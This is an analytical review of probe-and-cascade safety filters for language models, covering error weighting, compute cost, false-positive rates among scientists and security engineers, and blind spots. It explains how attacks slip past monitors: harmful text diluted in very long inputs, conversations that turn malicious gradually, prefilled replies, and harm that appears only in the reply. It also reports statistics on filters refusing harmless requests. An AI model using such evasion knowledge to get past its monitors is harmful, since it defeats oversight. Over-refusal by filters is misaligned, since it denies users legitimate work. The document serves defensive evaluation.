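| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | training, test | 5 |
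| Attacks placed before, after or inside long code | test | 5 |
| Short attacks altered with known jailbreaks | test | 5 |
| Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | test | 5 |

The long coding questions averaged over 900,000 tokens. Even the collections used for training differed between the stages. For example, the ordinary short prompts used to set thresholds included no coding questions, while those in the test were all coding questions.

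The main result for each classifier is its test error, the weighted average of the nine error rates. Prompted to act as a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash had average error rates of 0.5% on the two ordinary collections, 16.9% on the two that resemble attacks, and 11.5% on the five collections of attacks. With the stated weights, its test error would be

(2 × 50 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 5 × 11.5) / 129 = 3.14%

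However, Kramár and colleagues report 2.04%. A weight of 2 instead of 5 for each collection of attacks gives exactly that:

(2 × 50 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 2 × 11.5) / 114 = 2.04%

The same change also reproduces the paper's reported errors for the probes, so missed attacks seem to have less weight in the published results than the paper states.

Under either weighting, a classifier can have a small test error without being nearly always right. A filter that never flagged anything would miss every attack, yet its test error on the published scale would be only 8.8%.

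| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window attention probe, switched to maximums after training | 2.50% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
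| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 8.63% |

The best probes came close to the two larger language models and clearly beat the smallest. The linear probes did badly, but this is weak evidence against Anthropic's choice of a linear probe, because the linear probes tested here read one layer instead of all of them and were trained with software tuned for larger probes. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained with that software had a median AUROC of 81%, compared with 94% for a linear method from earlier work.

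The paper's text says that the rolling-window probe with maximums outperforms all the language models, but Flash has the lowest error in the main table. The claim may be left over from an earlier version that gave missed attacks less weight. Under that weighting, two other rolling-window probes beat all three language models, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88%. The probe named in the text had an error of 0.95%, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.94%.

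### The trade-off between cost and error

Kramár and colleagues built cascades by combining the rolling-window attention probe with each of the three language models, and plotted test error against compute. As the filter defers more prompts to the language model, the error falls from that of the probe alone to a minimum, then rises again because the language model starts to replace the probe's correct decisions with wrong ones.

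Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, even though the cost estimate left out Pro's reasoning tokens. A more expensive second stage is therefore not always worth it, even for the few prompts that reach it.

For the cascade with Flash, the paper's two figures for the share deferred and a separate claim about cost imply different savings:

| Figure in the paper | Implied cost compared with Flash on all prompts |
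|---|---|
| defers 8% of prompts | 1/12.5 |
| defers about 3% of prompts (appendix) | 1/33 |
| beats Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost | 1/50 |

The first two describe the same lowest-error setting, so they can't both be the share of the same prompts. The third may refer to a setting that uses less compute but at which the cascade still does better than Flash. It could also reflect prompt length, since a language model uses far less compute on a short prompt than on one with a million tokens. At most, these figures support a saving of somewhere between 12 and 50 times.

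The error bars overlap, so it is uncertain whether the cascade is more accurate than Flash. They are 95% confidence intervals, but they measure different things for probes and language models. Each probe was the one that did best on the validation data out of 100 training runs, and its interval shows how much the result might change with another 100 runs. A language model's interval shows how much the result might change with different test prompts. The cascade's interval combines both kinds of variation. The study gives good evidence that a cascade can perform about as well as Flash with much less compute, but only weak evidence that it performs better.

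### Costs the formula leaves out

A two-stage filter can add little delay on average while making a few users wait much longer. Suppose the second stage takes half a second and runs on 5.5% of exchanges. The average delay is under 0.03 seconds, but everyone whose exchange is escalated waits the full half second. These delays will often affect the same people, such as biologists and security engineers, because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

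Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a single small classifier can check a prompt while the protected model is processing it, so it doesn't have to delay the reply. The second stage of a cascade can't start until the first flags something. If that happens halfway through a reply, the second stage has to process the whole conversation before it can classify the next words. The operator can pause the reply in the meantime, or let it continue and risk showing the user harmful text.

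The formula treats all exchanges as requiring equal compute, but a long conversation takes more compute to classify than a short one and has more chances to cross the probe's threshold. If 5.5% of exchanges were escalated and these were three times as long as the others, the second stage would process about 15% of all tokens, and the saving would fall from a factor of 18 to less than 7.

Very long texts cost even more than their length suggests, because a language model's attention layers compare each token with the earlier ones. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-8B needs this many operations to read S tokens:

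16 billion × S + 262,144 × S²

The second term adds less than 7% at 4,000 tokens, the length of the longest texts in their data, and they ignored it. It equals the first term at about 61,000 tokens and is 16 times as large at a million.

The formula covers only the compute used to run the filter, not to train the probe. Training usually takes little compute. It took McKenzie and colleagues at most two hours on one GPU once they had stored the activations, and they spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including failed experiments.

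Kramár and colleagues found that adding long inputs to the training data made training an attention probe 22 times as expensive. A million-token prompt would produce about 8 gigabytes of activations from one layer if each token's vector had 4,096 two-byte numbers. The full set of activations did not fit in the fast memory of Google's processors, so the software had to keep moving data in and out.

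Training on longer prompts reduced the attention probe's test error from 3.53% to 2.38%. The final AlphaEvolve design reached 2.53% after training only on short prompts, so Kramár and colleagues recommend better designs over longer training data. The 22-fold increase in training compute may still be small for a probe that is trained once and then screens millions of conversations. It matters more during research, when a team wants to train each design 100 times or test thousands of designs automatically.

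The 1% overhead that Anthropic reports is a share of compute and doesn't measure lost speed. Serving software that reads activations inefficiently might reduce throughput by 2%, which would be a larger overhead than the one reported for the whole filter.

The compute a cascade uses depends on its traffic, which an operator can't fully control. When the first stage is a probe, doubling the escalation rate almost doubles the filter's compute. In Anthropic's first cascade, raising the escalation rate from 10% to 20% would have increased compute by only 23%, because the first stage used most of it, and that amount didn't depend on escalations.

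The rate at which the probe sends prompts to the second stage could rise because a new product attracts more scientists, a news story prompts many questions about a virus, or the probe works less well after an update to the protected model. Someone could also overload the second stage on purpose by sending many harmless prompts that look suspicious. The operator needs either enough spare hardware to handle these peaks or a rule for what to do when the second stage is full. Allowing the excess prompts could let jailbreaks through, while refusing them would block many harmless requests.

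## How often are harmless requests refused?

Anthropic's production filter refuses about 0.05% of queries, including real attacks. In its announcement, Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers and calls it an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. A closer comparison in Anthropic's own data shows a much smaller drop.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The two figures measure different things. Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations when they added classifiers for chemical weapons alone. Cunningham and colleagues measured the share of all queries that their filter refused, and that filter also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

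Some of these differences make the drop look too small. A fall to 0.05% from the 1.74% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the broader set of weapons would be a 97% drop. Counting queries instead of conversations makes the drop look too large, because a conversation can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a conversation of ten queries would have a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal, which is more than 0.38%. Refusals probably cluster in the same conversations, so the real chance should be lower than 0.5%.

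The 0.38% is also imprecise. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the first system that the increase was not statistically significant. A sample of 5,000 conversations is too small to measure rates this low. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it would contain two or three refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues also report refusal rates on production traffic for four of their own systems, all of which cover the broader set of weapons.

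| System | Protected model | Refusal rate | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

In this comparison, the production filter refuses 32% fewer queries than the older design. Most of the headline drop, from 0.38% to 0.073%, therefore came from changes to the two-classifier system, the change in what Anthropic counted, or both, rather than from exchange classifiers, cascades or probes.

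The probe saved a great deal of compute, but the new filter refuses 140 more queries per million than the cascade it replaced, an increase of 39%. The probe could be responsible, because its confident mistakes can outweigh the external classifier's score. But the two filters protected different models, in different months and with different users, so the new filter's traffic may have contained more suspicious queries.

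The refusal rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Anthropic set the older pair and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and both refused less than that in production.

The rates may also have been measured differently. According to a caption in the paper, all four come from the first week after deployment. But according to the main text, the filter with the probe ran in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring live traffic without blocking anything. This could lower the number of flags, because users have no refused questions to rephrase and resend. It could also raise the number, because a conversation that a blocking filter would have stopped can continue and trigger more flags.

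### How many refusals are correct?

A refusal rate doesn't show how many of the refused queries were harmless. That depends on how common attacks are.

Suppose one million exchanges include ten real attacks and the filter refuses 500 of them. Even if it catches all ten attacks, the other 490 refusals are mistakes, so at most 2% of refusals are correct. The false positive rate is still only 0.049%, because 999,990 of the exchanges are harmless.

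The next table keeps the number of refusals at 500 but varies the number of attacks. It assumes that the filter catches as many attacks as it can.

| Attacks per million exchanges | Correct refusals, at most | Harmless exchanges refused, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (2%) | 490 |
| 100 | 100 (20%) | 400 |
| 250 | 250 (50%) | 250 |
| 500 | 500 (100%) | 0 |

If attacks are as rare as in the first row, most refusals would be mistaken even with half the false positive rate. The filter would refuse 245 harmless requests and ten attacks, so about 4% of its refusals would be correct.

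A single flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it. If ten requests per million are attacks, an operator who suspended an account after every refusal would be wrong at least 49 times out of 50. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they seem, because a virologist's harmless questions may trigger the filter repeatedly for the same reason.

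### Scientists and security engineers

Even when the average is 0.05%, the rate can be much higher for some users. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but they don't say by how much. Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with the first system, whose false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. Their rules for choosing thresholds let the classifiers add up to five percentage points to the false positive rate on OR-Bench, a collection of innocent questions that sound dangerous, but only 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

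A small group can receive a large share of the refusals without changing the average refusal rate. Suppose life scientists send 1% of a million exchanges and receive half of the 500 refusals. The filter then refuses 2.5% of their exchanges and 0.025% of everyone else's. A scientist who sends 40 messages a day would be refused about once a day, while another user who sends the same number would be refused about once every 100 days.

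Kramár and colleagues measured this kind of gap for filters against cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts collected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers exploited a flaw in Apache Struts to break into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, or whether a piece of code has vulnerabilities. The table compares false positive rates on these questions and on ordinary traffic, with each classifier used alone. Kramár and colleagues tested several probes, and the table shows the rolling-window attention probe they selected for further experiments.

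| Harmless prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary coding questions with very long code | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |

The probe flagged short security questions about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, Pro over 30 times as often and Flash nearly 50 times as often. Compared with Flash, the probe flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts but fewer than half as many security questions. On a mix of the two, the probe would have fewer false positives than Flash only if security questions made up more than about 5% of the prompts.

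Pro looks best in this table, but it missed 16% of short attacks, while the probe and Flash each missed 8.6%. Rewording the language models' prompt didn't remove this trade-off. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other versions, and none had both fewer false positives and fewer missed attacks than the original.

The results for security questions are less certain than those for ordinary traffic, probably because the samples were much smaller. The test included 33,132 ordinary short prompts. The paper's table of sample sizes omits the security questions, but nearly all the published percentages fit 149 short questions and 61 conversations. If those sizes are right, the probe wrongly flagged 10 of the short questions and Flash wrongly flagged 21, which is a fairly clear difference. On conversations, the probe and Pro would differ by only one wrong flag, seven against eight.

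### How the weights change the ranking

The ranking of the classifiers depends on how much each kind of mistake counts in the test error. The table compares the results before and after Kramár and colleagues raised the weight of missed attacks fivefold.

| Classifier | Test error with the lower weight | Test error with the higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
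| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

The change reverses the order of all three.

The two language models made the same decisions in both columns because they answer yes or no and have no threshold to adjust. Flash moves from last to first because it misses relatively few attacks, and missed attacks count for more under the higher weight. The higher weight also lowered the probe's threshold, so the probe flagged more ordinary prompts. It flagged 6.7% of short security questions, up from 2.0%, and 11.5% of security conversations, up from 1.6%.

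Most of this increase affected security engineers, which is easy to overlook because of the weights. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable, so they give each percentage point of them one twenty-fifth the weight of a percentage point on ordinary traffic. This may suit a general chat service, where few people ask such questions. A company that sells a coding assistant to security teams would need different weights, and might then choose a different classifier.

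### What happens to a flagged request

A false positive does less damage if the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's newest filters often pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a cyberattack filter with the same two-stage design as the production filter. Its probe escalates anything it classifies as related to cybersecurity. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests the filter blocks.

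When Anthropic launched Fable 5, flagged biology requests also fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends them to Opus 5, which is capable but knows less about biology than Fable 5. Customers who build their own products on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves, and Anthropic's guide recommends using either a feature on Anthropic's servers or code in the customer's own software. Without one of these, a flagged request presumably fails.

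Falling back to a weaker model matters little when the question is easy, since either model should give a good answer to "What is protein?" It matters more when the task is hard enough to need the stronger model, which is often why the person chose that model.

Fallbacks also make it easier for a developer to accept more false positives. Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it tuned them for robustness first. At launch, it used the fallback for every topic related to biology and cybersecurity so it could release the model sooner for everything else. The biology category included lab methods and molecular mechanisms, which may explain why such a basic question about protein triggered the filter.

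Some professionals can also avoid the filter by using Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Vetted people and organisations can apply for access, and biologists can do so through a Life Sciences Verification Program. A similar programme for cybersecurity did not yet include Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, so Anthropic recommended that members use Opus 5 for work that Fable blocks. Verification suits the problem well because false positives are concentrated among people whose profession an organisation can often confirm. It probably helps students and independent researchers less.

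OpenAI also varies its safeguards by account, but in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra refuses more cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. If a company assesses that risk partly from earlier flags, the base-rate problem applies here too, and past false positives could lead to stricter treatment of people with unusual but legitimate jobs.

### What counts as a false positive

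Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block it, which leaves out many harmless requests. For example, Fable 5.1's filter is meant to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers do this more often than defenders. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for these searches, but it doesn't count blocking them as a false positive.

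A developer can therefore reduce refusals of harmless requests by making the classifier more accurate or by changing what it is supposed to block. Anthropic has done some of both. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, which is a change of policy. Outsiders need to know the policy to tell the two kinds of change apart. For Fable 5, Anthropic has published which cybersecurity harms the classifiers are and are not meant to prevent.

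Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filter has fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but is still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It attributes the higher trigger rate relative to Opus 5 to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. In *Claude Opus 5*, a blog review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than the older ones. He adds that their trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%.

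These comparisons show progress, but users can't use them to work out how often they will encounter the filter. An 85% reduction would leave a rate of 0.3% if the older classifiers triggered on 2% of traffic, but 0.03% if they triggered on 0.2%. The benchmark does give absolute rates, but its difficult technical tasks will trigger a filter much more often than ordinary conversation does.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but that test didn't include the extra filter on Fable 5.1, so it doesn't show how often the filter blocks such requests. The figures for Fable and Opus 5 also can't be assumed to apply to newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, whose classifiers, thresholds and policies may all be different.

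## What does the first stage miss when the input differs from its training data?

A simple gate can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe passes, however good the second stage is. These misses become more common under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the probe's training data. Such a shift can happen even if nobody is trying to fool the probe. For example, a user might paste in an entire codebase, or a conversation might turn harmful only after several ordinary messages.

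An operator can lower the escalation threshold, train the probe on more varied data, or rely on the second stage. Which of these works depends on why the probe gave the input a low score.

Much of the evidence comes from Google's study of requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues report how many attacks each classifier missed when used alone, at a threshold chosen for refusing requests. A first stage would normally use a lower threshold, so it should miss fewer attacks.

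### Harmful passages in very long inputs

An attention probe divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens in a prompt, so the surrounding text reduces the weight on a harmful passage. Suppose a prompt has 20 harmful tokens whose attention scores are 6 points higher than those of ordinary tokens. Each harmful token then gets e^6, or about 403, times the weight of an ordinary one. The table shows the effect of lengthening the prompt if harmful tokens have a value of 5 and ordinary tokens a value of −1.

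| Ordinary tokens | Harmful tokens' share of the weight | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89% | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 7.5% | −0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | −0.95 |

A prompt with no harmful tokens would score −1, and at a million tokens the attack scores almost the same, so a threshold low enough to catch it would probably flag most long prompts.

The harmful tokens' attention scores would have to be about 13 points higher than the other tokens' scores, instead of 6, to keep 89% of the weight among a million others. Training on short prompts does little to teach a probe such a large difference, because 6 points is enough for those prompts.

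Google's tests with very long code show the same effect. The table compares the attacks each classifier missed with the long harmless prompts it flagged.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% |
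| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, trained with softmax weights | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The two probes that average over the whole text miss nearly all long attacks. The rolling-window probe avoids this problem because it averages a harmful passage with at most nine other tokens. It also missed fewer long attacks than Flash, but the difference could be chance. Nearly all the published rates fit a test of 231 long attacks, in which case the probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14.

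Probes that take a maximum are more likely to raise a false alarm as the prompt gets longer. Suppose each stretch of 1,000 harmless tokens has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one. A harmless prompt of a million tokens has 1,000 stretches, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The second stage can clear these false alarms, but it must process as many tokens for a single million-token prompt as for 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Escalating 13.5% of very long prompts could therefore use up much of the compute the cascade was meant to save.

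When Kramár and colleagues lowered the thresholds by giving missed attacks more weight, the plain attention probe's miss rate on long attacks fell only from 92.2% to 87.9%, while the rolling-window probe's fell from 10.0% to 3.0%. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, which shows that its design can handle long inputs, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

An operator could also escalate every input above a certain length, whatever its score. This would work only if the second stage handles long inputs well. Flash Lite, as the second stage, would still miss more than half of the attacks.

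Dilution shouldn't affect Anthropic's linear probe, which takes the highest value of a moving average, but its false alarms may increase with input length. The comparison by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't settle this because it has a 20,000-token limit.

### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

A user might ask how a type of office network checks passwords, then which versions had security flaws, then for a script that tests for one of those flaws, and finally how to run the script on a company's network without being noticed. A security engineer could have sent any of the early messages. The harmful purpose becomes clear only when you read the last message with the others.

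The table shows Google's results on synthetic conversations of this kind and on security conversations that stay harmless.

| Classifier | Malicious conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 19.7% |
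| Linear probe, moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% |

The rolling-window probe missed about twice as many malicious conversations as Flash. The miss rates are consistent with 68 misses for the probe and 35 for Flash in a test of 259 conversations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The probe may do worse because it detects runs of ten consecutive tokens that seem harmful, while the evidence in these conversations is spread over several messages. The protected model's later activations do carry earlier context, but the probe has to learn to recognize it, and only 41 of its 3,175 training prompts were multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues did not test how much adding more of them would help.

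Training on one kind of shift helped only a little with another. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.3% of malicious conversations, compared with 35.9% for the one trained only on short prompts. Fixing one weakness probably won't eliminate the others.

Lowering the threshold works better here than for diluted attacks. Giving missed attacks more weight reduced the rolling-window probe's miss rate from 39.4% to 26.3%, but the probe also flagged more harmless security conversations. A first stage could lower its threshold further.

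The moving-average linear probe is an extreme example. It flags three quarters of harmless security conversations, so it would be a poor filter by itself, but it misses few malicious ones and flags only 1.0% of ordinary short prompts. It could be a reasonable first stage for short inputs on a general chat service, where few conversations are about security. The probe ranks near the bottom on Google's test error because that error is calculated as if every flag were a final decision.

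A simple gate using the rolling-window probe and Flash at the table's thresholds would catch at most 73.7% of malicious conversations, while Flash alone catches 86.5%. If the probe and Flash missed entirely different conversations, the gate would catch only 60.2%.

### Harm that appears only in the reply

Google's probes use only the activations for the user's input, which don't change once the reply begins. If a model answered the same ambiguous prompt once with general advice and once with a working attack, an input probe would give both exchanges the same score.

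A first stage that reads only the prompt can't separate two exchanges with identical scores at any threshold, and more training data can't add information that the prompt doesn't contain. A second stage that reads the reply could tell them apart, but the first stage would send it either both exchanges or neither. The first stage therefore has to monitor the reply as well, as Anthropic's probe does. Kramár and colleagues call training probes on model outputs an important direction for future work.

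Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, makes a related theoretical argument about defences that compare activations at one layer with a region considered benign. If such a defence acts only when activations fall outside the region, it will miss any attack whose activations stay inside it, even if it checks again after every token.

This argument is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show that real attacks produce such activations. Mitra tested this with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Mitra proposed a linear probe that reads the first few tokens the model generates after the attacker's text. In November 2026, Mitra added a note to the paper saying that errors in the evaluation code had left its experimental results unsupported, including those for the probe. The paper therefore gives a reason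 to monitor replies but no evidence of how well its method works.

Other studies show that detectors can find harm early in a reply. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares three detectors on 813 unsafe replies from Qwen3GuardTest, a public test set. The detectors are ToRA, the paper's own lightweight detector for models that people run locally; SingProbe, an activation probe; and Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model. The paper measures each detector's delay as the median number of tokens between the start of the harmful content and the flag.

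| Detector | Unsafe replies caught at a 5% false positive rate | Delay at 5% | Delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

Part of the difference in delay may come from the decision rules, since Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row and ToRA needs only one. The ranking also changes with the test data. On another benchmark, SingStreamBench, SingProbe had an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 94.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8% for ToRA. A developer who tested on only one benchmark could choose the wrong detector for real traffic.

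A very early flag can be a mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a test in which people marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies. Two detectors, Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, often triggered well before that token, which the paper attributes to overreacting to keywords. Some of these flags may have been good predictions, because the replies did later become harmful. Finding out would require a comparison with harmless replies that begin the same way.

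Partial replies can also differ from a detector's training data. SIREN, a detector described in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), was designed to classify complete texts. It monitors a reply by repeatedly scoring the text so far, without further training, so early in a reply it has to classify fragments unlike the complete texts it was trained on. Anthropic's weighted loss addresses this problem by training the probe on partial exchanges from the start.

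### Detecting risk without judging the request

A probe can fail when the format of the input differs from its training data, as with long inputs or conversations that lead gradually to a harmful request. It can also fail on a short, ordinary request if it has learned to recognize dangerous subjects instead of dangerous requests.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have similar wording, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help spreading a piece of malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them.

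The main probes were linear probes for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. To train each probe, Schwarz averaged the activations for 100 harmful requests and for 100 ordinary instructions, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of a separate group of harmful requests.

The probes' AUROCs were at least 99.6% on broad test data, but only 70.1% to 86.0% on the main set of 70 pairs. The table shows how many requests in these pairs each probe flagged at its original threshold.

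| Protected model | Harmful requests flagged, out of 70 | Legitimate requests flagged, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 |

The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, a public dataset. A low false positive rate on one set of difficult questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

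The probes scored the harmful request higher than its legitimate counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores also varied by topic, so a legitimate request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another, and no single threshold worked well across topics. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs from the same set, the average of the false positive and false negative rates was between 23% and 33%.

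### What this means for a first stage

These results would rule out using the probes as stand-alone filters, but they are less of a problem for a first stage. The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, so the second stage would receive nearly all of them. It would also receive most of the legitimate requests on the same topics. If such requests made up 3% of traffic and the probe escalated 90% of them, they would add 2.7 percentage points to the escalation rate, which is about half the escalation rate of Anthropic's production filter. In a product for security teams, the probe might escalate almost everything and save very little compute.

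Schwarz also trained other classifiers on the same activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They flagged fewer legitimate requests in the main set, at most 21%, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Missing harmful requests is the more serious failure for a first stage, because the second stage never receives them. A lower threshold would catch some of them, but would also escalate more legitimate requests.

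Schwarz fixed much of this problem for three of the models by training probes on matched pairs. These probes reached AUROCs of 98.0% to 99.5% on held-out pairs, and 93.0% to 98.2% on two further sets of pairs. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the requests, but probes trained on broad data hadn't learned to use it.

Some of that information may be wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached about 98% on the broad test, so a high score there doesn't require understanding intent. It fell to 54% on the matched pairs, close to guessing. After training on matched pairs it reached 95.5%, so the harmful and legitimate requests still differed in wording. Adding activations to text-only classifiers did not clearly improve them.

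An earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (2025), paraphrased instructions to test whether probes depended on the wording. According to Schwarz, it found that classifiers based on short word sequences could compete with probes, and that controlled changes to the text made probes fail. The keyword problem that He and colleagues found in streaming probes may have a similar cause.

A capable second stage could probably tell most of these requests apart. Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge each request separately, and its judgments matched 94.2% of the labels. It was much more accurate than the probes, but a model this large would be an expensive second stage.

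The study is limited to pairs of synthetic, single-turn English requests, and no second person checked the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the two requests to be similarly framed in only 72.1% of pairs. Three of the five probes met all the criteria for failure that Schwarz had set in advance, and the other two gave mixed results. The main probes were trained on only 200 examples and read one layer, so they were much weaker than those in production systems.

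### Combining a rule with a situation

Whether a request is acceptable can depend on how two pieces of information relate to each other. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this with detectors that check whether a situation breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data.

Their own probe uses a difference of averages, like Schwarz's, and needs only ten labelled pairs. With Llama-3.2-1B as the protected model, its AUROC averaged 95.2% across 20 areas of regulation. When the researchers deleted the rule from the text, the average was 95.5%. Replacing the rule with one from an unrelated area gave the same result. The probe had apparently learned what violations usually sound like and did not use the rule.

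They then built a test in which this shortcut can't work, because neither the rule nor the situation alone is enough to predict the answer. Each of its 200 templates combines two rules with two situations. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep them for at least 90 days. Keeping records for 400 days breaks only the deletion rule, while deleting them after 30 days breaks only the retention rule.

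| Detector | AUROC | All four combinations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues' probe, without retraining | 50–54% | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on this test | 67.0% | 11.0% |
| Separate classifier given the rule as its policy | 53.5% | 1.0% |
| Language model answering in one token | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 84.9% | 74.4% |

Guessing would give an AUROC of 50% and get all four combinations right 6.25% of the time. More relevant training data helped the probe only slightly, and lowering the threshold can't help because the probe ranks cases almost at random.

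The last two rows suggest that a second stage doesn't always solve the problem. The same language model failed when it had to answer immediately and did much better when it could reason first. Sadhu and colleagues tested the reasoning version on only 40 templates and didn't give both versions equal compute, so they don't claim that reasoning is necessary. The result still supports using a reasoning model as the second stage, as OpenAI's biology filter does.

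The study gives some reason to doubt that a simple probe can reliably combine information from different places when no single part looks suspicious alone. A jailbreak filter sometimes has to do this, for example when the prompt contains a list of code words and the reply contains a recipe. But the test also requires reading a new rule in every prompt and comparing numbers, while a jailbreak filter usually enforces one fixed policy and most harmful requests don't involve comparing numbers.

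Sadhu and colleagues also trained their probe on ten of eleven collections of compliance and safety examples and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. The average AUROC was 72.8%, compared with 84.9% when the probe was trained on the same kind of data as the test. A classifier based on word frequencies also averaged 72.8%. Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings, and the researchers recommend setting a new threshold for each area.

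### How far these audits apply to production filters

Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer and scores the reply, which should help it compared with the probes in both audits. Its training data should also help. It was trained on a large synthetic collection that includes acceptable questions about dangerous subjects, which is closer to Schwarz's matched training than to the 200 broad examples. However, its extra false alarms on harmless scientific requests suggest that it shares some of the audited probes' weakness.

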